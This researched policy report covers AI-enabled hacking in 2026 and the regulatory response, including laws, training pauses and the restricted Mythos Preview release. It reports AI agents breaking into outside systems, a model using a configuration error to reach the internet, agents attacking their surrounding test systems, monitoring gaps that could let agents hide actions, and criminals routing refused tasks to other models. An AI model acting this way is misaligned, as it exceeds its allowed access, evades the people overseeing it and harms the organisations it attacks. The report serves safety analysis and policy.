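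Models from developers behind the leaders may already be capable of such break-ins. After the Hugging Face incident, Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI security company Tolmo, said his firm's agents had produced similar results without the latest models (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*). He offered no data and his firm may have a commercial interest in the claim, so his remark shows only that this is plausible.

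The absence of public reports is weak evidence that followers' agents had no comparable break-ins, because nobody knows how likely such a break-in is to become public. Suppose that each of seven followers had one during the year, and that each break-in independently had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.9^7$, or about 48%. If the chance of publication were 50%, the chance of hearing about none would be under 1%. Victims provide some check that doesn't depend on the developer, as Hugging Face did, but a victim that notices an intrusion still has to work out whose agent was responsible.

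The break-ins make it hard to believe that the leaders' own risk in the earlier calculation is negligible. But they can't settle whether the leaders or the followers are the more dangerous group, because similar incidents involving followers' agents may have gone unreported.

### Attackers who use several developers' models

Deliberate misuse fits the weakest-link argument better. On 21 October, the security start-up Straiker reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had largely automated its attacks on more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The group's agents ran on Anthropic's Claude, on Grok from Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), and on Kimi from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

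The figure of 400 counts targets, and Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* warns against reading it as 400 successful break-ins. The article also says nobody has independently verified the findings across all the targets. According to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), Straiker did find a database of 4,493 stolen records, including 903 account numbers. Straiker did not name the banks.

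The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that when Claude refused a task, the group's system passed it to Kimi, and if Kimi refused too, the system fell back on ordinary malware. This is close to a textbook case of substitution, because a refusal by the covered developer's model sent the work to an uncovered developer's model.

Yet according to SBS, the group used Claude models rather than Kimi to plan the attacks and direct the other agents. Criminals with a free choice would be unlikely to use a model that sometimes refuses unless it did some things better or more conveniently. Stricter checks at Anthropic would therefore probably have hindered the group, perhaps only by slowing it down, and that effect will shrink as followers' models improve.

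The developers also responded differently. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reported that Anthropic had cut off the group's access and Musk's company had begun an investigation, while Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot. Moonshot publishes open-weight models, so if the group was running its own copy of Kimi, Moonshot could not have cut it off anyway.

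In a similar, earlier campaign between 10 and 15 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker used Kimi, an older version of Claude and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against as many as 100 organisations. The security firm Gambit estimated that the hacker got into at least 30 websites, accessed data from more than 600,000 credit cards and spent only about $8,000, according to El Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة*.

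### The training pauses

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra*, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* and OODA Loop's summary of Anthropic's measures.

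| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still stopped at the end of August |
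| Anthropic | Outside contractors' hacking tests of unreleased models | No end date given at the end of August |
| Anthropic | Its own tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" |

The pauses were partial. During its August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and let other research restart once it met new security rules. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed its own pauses and called for a way to slow the whole industry together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this at length in September. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but Gizmodo reports that this began in early April, well before the company knew about its break-ins.

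A pause removes the risk from the stopped work only while it lasts, so any lasting benefit has to come from what the company fixes in the meantime. OpenAI made substantial changes. Its automated monitoring had not covered some training and test runs in which models used tools such as web access. It extended the monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and said this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found routes to the live internet, and OpenAI says it closed these routes before training resumed.

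It is unclear whether OpenAI's agents are now much safer. The most encouraging figure is from a simulation OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident to test whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and the newer model, Astra, in none. But OpenAI ran the simulation itself and modelled it on an incident it was trying not to repeat, so Astra may do worse in situations less like that incident. OpenAI also credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running research projects, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the pause contributed.

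The September pause, however, was a response to a new incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI says it contained the incident, which would be an improvement on July, but the August repairs had left gaps.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

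A fair test would compare the rate of break-ins before and after the pauses, with equally thorough monitoring in both periods. Neither company has published such a comparison. Incident counts alone could mislead, because better monitoring would raise the count even if the agents were behaving better.

There is also no good evidence on whether followers copied the precautions or used the time to catch up. The pauses alone can't have narrowed the gap much. Mother Jones puts the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and of OpenAI's two company-wide interruptions, one lasted two weeks and the other 11 days.

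## Laws and tests that stop at large or closed developers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California law covering companies of OpenAI's size had been in force for six months. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models. All four laws use size to decide which developers they cover. The Trump administration's voluntary testing programme reportedly uses openness instead, excluding open-weight models regardless of who makes them.

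### Four laws with a size limit

*California SB 53* (2025) covers any developer that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

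The law requires large companies to write down their own rules, as the leading ones had already done voluntarily, and then to follow them. It doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies both limits but gives developers less time to report an incident. Illinois follows the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main addition in the Illinois law is a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. The starting dates below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

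| Law | Size limit | Main duty | Start | Foreign and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | No exemption for either |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Covered if the model operates even partly in the state |
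| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same kind of framework, plus a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ operations, no revenue test | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Covered if the model is on the EU market |

The EU's computing-power limit only creates a presumption. The European Commission can add a model that used less computing power, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong on the list. The limit is ten times lower than the one in the state laws and ignores revenue, so it covers much smaller developers. The EU law also lightens some duties for open-weight developers, but not for those whose models pose systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points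 out that California makes companies publish their reports, whereas the EU has them report to regulators.

California's legislators knowingly left some developers out of SB 53. They wrote in its findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also accepted that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The statute requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 2027. Because the reviewers must keep the law aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier, they could raise the limit just as companies behind the frontier reach it.

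Federal action could weaken or replace the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to discourage state regulation of AI, which Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described as a threat to SB 53. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the draft would put federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would mostly shift supervision of large companies from the states to the federal government and leave the set of supervised companies largely the same.

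Senator Maria Cantwell has since proposed her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worthwhile only if it overrides state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. Members of the newly elected Congress wanted stricter rules than the administration did, and *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

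### Voluntary tests for closed models

The federal government has a voluntary testing programme. In June, Trump signed an order asking leading developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. AI Central reports that an earlier draft allowed for 90 days, and that the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme would leave out Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times. Hess (2026) reported a day later in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were also exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its exact terms are hard to check.

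On its face, this exempts open-weight models, for which early testing matters most because their developers can't restrict them after release. Early access would also give defenders up to 30 days to prepare before a model's release, time they don't get when an open-weight model is released untested.

Exempting open-weight models from the voluntary American testing programme may change very little for Chinese developers. Moonshot would have no obligation to submit a model, and officials can download and test it after release. The exemption matters more for American open-weight developers, who might have agreed to early tests if the government had asked. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

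### Where five developers fall

Companies don't always publish the figures needed to tell whether a developer is above the state or EU limit. A common rule of thumb for rough estimates is that training takes about six operations for each parameter in use, per *token*, or fragment of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters and nine trillion tokens, comes to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Both are above the EU limit and below the state limit.

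DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU limit and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer Chinese models may have used far more. The Straits Times mentions an agreement for Moonshot to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is plausible for a recent high-end chip, all 20,000 would pass the EU limit in about two weeks and the American one in just under five months. So Moonshot could have crossed the American limit, but only by using most of those chips to train a single model for months.

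| Developer | Heavier duties in the state laws | EU's 10²⁵ limit | US voluntary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Probably inside: ample revenue, and recent models probably large enough | Inside | Inside for closed models only |
| Nvidia | Uncertain: ample revenue, but its own models may be too small | Inside | Outside for open-weight models |
| DeepSeek | Uncertain on both computing power and revenue | Uncertain | Outside for open-weight models |
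| Moonshot | Probably outside: revenue probably too low | Probably inside | Outside for open-weight models |
| Z.ai | Probably outside, for the same reason | Uncertain | Outside for open-weight models |

It is unclear whether DeepSeek exceeds the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates under common control. DeepSeek's founder also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose income could put DeepSeek over the threshold even if DeepSeek itself earns little. Moonshot and Z.ai would still have the lighter duties if they trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

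A law can apply to a developer and still be hard to enforce against it. New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company with the heavier duties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would be difficult to collect even that from a company with no office or assets in the United States.

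The size limits can also miss smaller developers that build on a leader's model. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer uses for its own training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention the much larger amount a rival used to build the model being copied. A follower could therefore get much of a leader's capability while staying below the limit. Likewise, a small company that downloads an open-weight model and trains its safeguards away doesn't become a covered developer, because the law only covers developers that have used 10²⁶ operations themselves.

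### Why cover the largest companies at all

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) agree that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Part of its ability came from spending longer on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. How to measure training compute is also contentious, since lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed runs or the computing power used to make artificial training data.

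Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless want the law to single out a few companies based on their spending, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

Their main reason is that experts disagree about how large the risks are, how to measure them and when they will arrive, so regulation should for now mainly help the public and policymakers find out. The companies building the most advanced systems have much of the relevant information, and in the United States there are only five to ten of them. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would work against this aim, because a company could avoid it by not looking for such capabilities.

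They also argue that many dangers come from a company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. The 2026 break-ins support this point, since the models' behaviour mattered, but so did badly isolated test environments and unread logs.

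SB 53 mixes the two approaches. A company comes under the law because of its model's size, and its framework must then cover matters such as cybersecurity and internal use. But the framework only has to apply to models above the size limit, so a company that is plainly covered could still leave out a small, capable model like o1-mini.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, also favours starting with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting leaves society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later.

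### Whether the information comes in time

This argument is convincing when risk is cumulative, because evidence about accidents at the covered companies can make those companies safer whatever other developers do. The argument is harder to make for threshold risk, because the evidence has to lead to action before the developers behind them reach the same capability.

Suppose that officials learn about a leader's dangerous new capability $r$ months after the leader reaches it, and need another $a$ months to respond. They are in time for a follower with a lag of $L$ months if

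$$r + a < L.$$

If the response is a new statute, $a$ is long. California's legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. The best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind, so a law passed at California's pace would probably come too late even if officials learned of a new capability at once.

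Using existing powers would be faster, but neither California nor New York lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. Officials there can punish a company for breaking its own framework or for hiding something, which doesn't help if the framework is too weak. The European Commission can go further and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, but it can't recall open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

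$r$ may also be larger than the short deadlines suggest, because SB 53's 15-day clock starts when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI missed the signs for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and none of the known break-ins did. Property damage counts only when it comes from a catastrophe, which for property means more than $1 billion in losses.

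OpenAI might still have had to report the Hugging Face case under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to get around controls. But that clause requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk and excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, so a company could argue that it did not apply. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

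Officials also have few ways to check what companies tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should partly fix this, since they will apply to many of the same companies and much the same promises, but they don't start until 2028. California will publish yearly summaries of incidents without naming the developers, and these may contain too little detail for a company to learn from a rival's accident.

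Defenders can also act on the leaders' reports without waiting for a new law, so their $a$ can be much shorter. The reports describe what followers will probably be able to do some months later, which helps a bank or a hospital decide how soon to replace old software. This benefit depends on covering the leaders, because defenders would learn little new from a report by a developer a year behind.

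Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that covering a few large companies won't be adequate if models well behind the frontier can help people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer. A second set of rules for developers behind the frontier could work while there are only a few of them. Once there are many, governments might have to restrict who may possess a powerful model, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without cooperation between countries. They most confidently support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of the most advanced models. They add that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own and need their own rules.

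### Rules for those who build a model and those who adapt it

Some critics would rather regulate the businesses that use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in those industries matters as much as managing risks from the most advanced models, and that model developers can't manage all the risks themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, shows how regulating only one layer of the AI industry can go wrong.

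In the simplest version of their model, the creator of a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, say for medical screening, play a game with five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The creator pays to bring the system to some level of safety, $c$.
4. The specialist pays to raise it to a final level, $s$, or leaves it as it is.
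5. They sell the product, and a safer product earns more.

Either company can walk away if it would lose money, and then both get nothing. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If the companies split revenue evenly and every cost and price is set to 1, the creator's profit is $\tfrac{1}{2}s - c^2$ and the specialist's is $\tfrac{1}{2}s - (s - c)^2$.

Without any rule, the creator brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and puts that duty on the specialist alone. The creator now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the creator does nothing, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist does the minimum, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

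| Minimum level required | Creator's level | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist: 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Creator: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Creator: 0.5 and specialist: 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the creator gains more by carrying on as before. Above 0.5, the rule can't lower safety, because it requires more than the companies would have done anyway. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that for every fixed division of revenue in which both companies get a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. In a more complex example with three specialists, safety fell in two of the three products.

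Rules that cover both companies do better. In the last row, safety doubles and each company earns more than it did without rules. An informal agreement wouldn't achieve this, because once the creator has brought the system to 0.5, the specialist makes more money by stopping at 0.75. The creator can foresee that, so it holds back. A binding rule prevents the specialist from stopping there, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

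The state laws discussed above mostly bind creators, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. Some other measures come closer to it. Colorado has replaced its broad AI law with a narrower one focused on businesses that use AI. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would let states regulate uses of AI but not its development. If Congress kept the ban on state development rules but dropped the federal duties for large developers, binding rules would apply only to specialists. Judging by the model, weak rules would then be risky, and strong ones might work but take most of the specialists' profit.

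Backfiring also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company in the simple economic model would invest in safety without a rule, so the creator would have no effort to withdraw. A hospital may well pay for a screening tool that makes fewer mistakes, but it is less likely to pay extra because the underlying AI model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. The economic model therefore probably applies better to everyday product safety than to catastrophic risk. Its theorem also excludes creators that receive none of the revenue, such as a developer that gives away an open-weight model, which businesses then adapt without paying.

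We also can't use the model to tell whether a rule for large developers makes small ones less safe. Its two companies work on one product in turn, so either can leave work for the other. OpenAI and Moonshot build rival products, and OpenAI can't meet its own duties by relying on Moonshot to be careful. A size limit can still backfire through leakage, where customers or risky projects move to developers the rule doesn't cover, but the model leaves this out because it has no competing creator.

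## Claude Mythos Preview: holding a model back so that defenders go first

In a 2023 paper on computing efficiency, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained that better chips and training methods make any given capability cheaper, so more people can afford it, but also let the biggest spenders develop more advanced capabilities. The leaders therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow as it gets cheaper. In 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval between the two an "adaptation buffer", meaning time for society to prepare for a capability that it probably can't contain for ever.

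This interval gives defenders a head start only if the leader doesn't offer the model to everyone at once. In April 2026, Anthropic tried giving only defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was good at breaking into computers.

### Who got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that limited the model to selected organisations. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. The programme had about 50 partners in all, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of its models. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Plushcap's *Expanding Project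 Glasswing*).

The partners used the model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain them. Anthropic normally publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix is available, to give users time to update.

Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explained that no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Unauthorised people still gained access to it, according to an opinion article in The Indian Express, *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*.

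### How long the head start lasted

Within a week, on 14 April, OpenAI released a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a small group of vetted users, according to tomasus (2026) in *AI Digest*. Later that month it released GPT-5.5 to the public, and O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) reported that some people were calling it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". When Anthropic announced its model, the AI critic Gary Marcus had praised the company's restraint but warned that competitors might not show any, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*

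GPT-5.5 probably ended less of the head start than that description suggests. To attack a program, someone has to find a flaw and then build an *exploit*, which is code that takes advantage of it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit-building. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview. Some earlier comparisons made the two models look equal because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to separate them. GPT-5.5 also runs only on computers that OpenAI or its partners control, so OpenAI can monitor its users and ban them.

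Anthropic widened access in June, when it released Fable 5. This model shares a base with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic trained it to refuse offensive work and put a filter in front of it. Three days later, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using either model. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers (Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*), including defenders who had moved to Mythos 5.

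Open-weight models matter more for the length of the head start because criminals can remove their safeguards. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them with closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ran each one repeatedly through simulated attacks on company networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in mid-June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. From these results, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The American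 government's testing centre (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump from Mythos Preview. A few weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced the first candidate, GLM-5.3. It said that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* confirms that the weights came out after about two weeks, which puts their release at around 28 August. That was 143 days, or about 4.7 months, after the launch of Glasswing, including the two weeks of Z.ai's own delay.

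This figure is right only if GLM-5.3 had caught up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thinks it had, and repeats his judgement that it crossed the threshold "by all measures" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Anthropic's tests partly support him. On a set of known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

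Using Epoch's broader index, by contrast, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic has some reason to rate GLM-5.3 highly because it wants people to take the danger of open weights seriously, and so does Lambert, because he argues that the danger arrived and little happened. The broader index is probably the better guide to overall ability, but an attacker who wants to break into browsers needs only the skills that the narrower tests measure.

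The head start also depends on which skill defenders were trying to use first. Independent tests in June already placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview on the single skill of finding flaws (SecureWorld's *Alert*).

| What an open-weight model had to match | When it did | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in targeted tests | Mid-June (GLM-5.2) | About 2 months |
| Building exploits for known browser flaws | Around 28 August (GLM-5.3) | About 4.7 months |
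| Overall score on Epoch's index | Not by August; October or early November if the lag stayed at 6 to 7 months | 6 to 7 months, or longer |

Even the longest of these may overstate the restriction's effect, since followers would also have needed time to catch up after an open sale. The restriction did stop attackers from buying the model in the meantime, and it kept Mythos Preview's answers away from competitors who might have trained on them. The security firm Graphistry raised the possibility that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 by training on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both of which were on general sale (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Z.ai did train on those answers, restricting one model slows such copying only while the models on public sale remain much weaker.

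### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 in one version, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was much slower in open-source software. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones by hand and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

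The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and repairs come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The September figures come from an independent count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, made around the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | Early September |
|---|---|---|
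| Flagged by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last entry has two numbers because Anthropic's records are inconsistent. Its dashboard listed 421 repairs, but Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 in the detailed list behind it. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't explain (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

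Even on the higher count, maintainers had fixed about a sixth of what Anthropic had reported to them, and less than 2% of everything its models had flagged. The second figure understates progress, because many flagged items will turn out to be duplicates, harmless or wrong. It is fairer to compare the rate of repair with the backlog. Between May and September, maintainers fixed a little over 90 reported flaws a month. Excluding withdrawn reports, nearly 1,900 were still open, which would take about 20 months to clear at that rate. The rate could rise, and Anthropic says it misses some repairs that maintainers make quietly. But at the measured rate, the backlog would take several times the length of the head start to clear, even without the findings Anthropic had yet to report.

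The delay arose because people have to reproduce each flaw, write it up, design a repair and test it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that progress is now limited by checking flaws and absorbing repairs rather than by finding flaws.

Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, business customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Large software companies also sped up. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before Mythos Preview. Epoch acknowledges that some of the increase reflects greater effort. Vendors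 usually publish a flaw when they have a repair for it, so these figures suggest that the big companies made far more use of the head start than the volunteer projects did.

Access to fixes is also uneven. Saini writes in *AI Openness* that several security companies now pool flaws found by AI and send the fixes to subscribers or approved members before telling everyone else. A hospital that isn't a member may get its fix at about the time attackers learn of the flaw.

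### How a published repair can help an attacker

If a project publishes repaired code before users can install it, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and work out how to attack everyone who hasn't updated. Epoch calls this interval the *patch gap*. Exploiting it used to take an expert or access to one of the best closed models.

On 29 October, Epoch published a test of whether GLM-5.3 could do the work. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it ships them, with descriptions that make them look like ordinary improvements. Epoch gave the model each version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release (Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). Epoch told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work alone for up to 48 hours.

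It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). No provider's safeguards stopped the work. Epoch then spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed.

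The six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it sounds. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment that a low-budget criminal would not start with. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on one additional flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder. Epoch makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

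Still, the study makes the delay between repair and release look much more dangerous. The median gap was 19 days for the Firefox repairs that Anthropic examined, so an attacker who needs two days would have 17 left to use the result. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates, which cuts that window to about five days. Mozilla could shrink it further by keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

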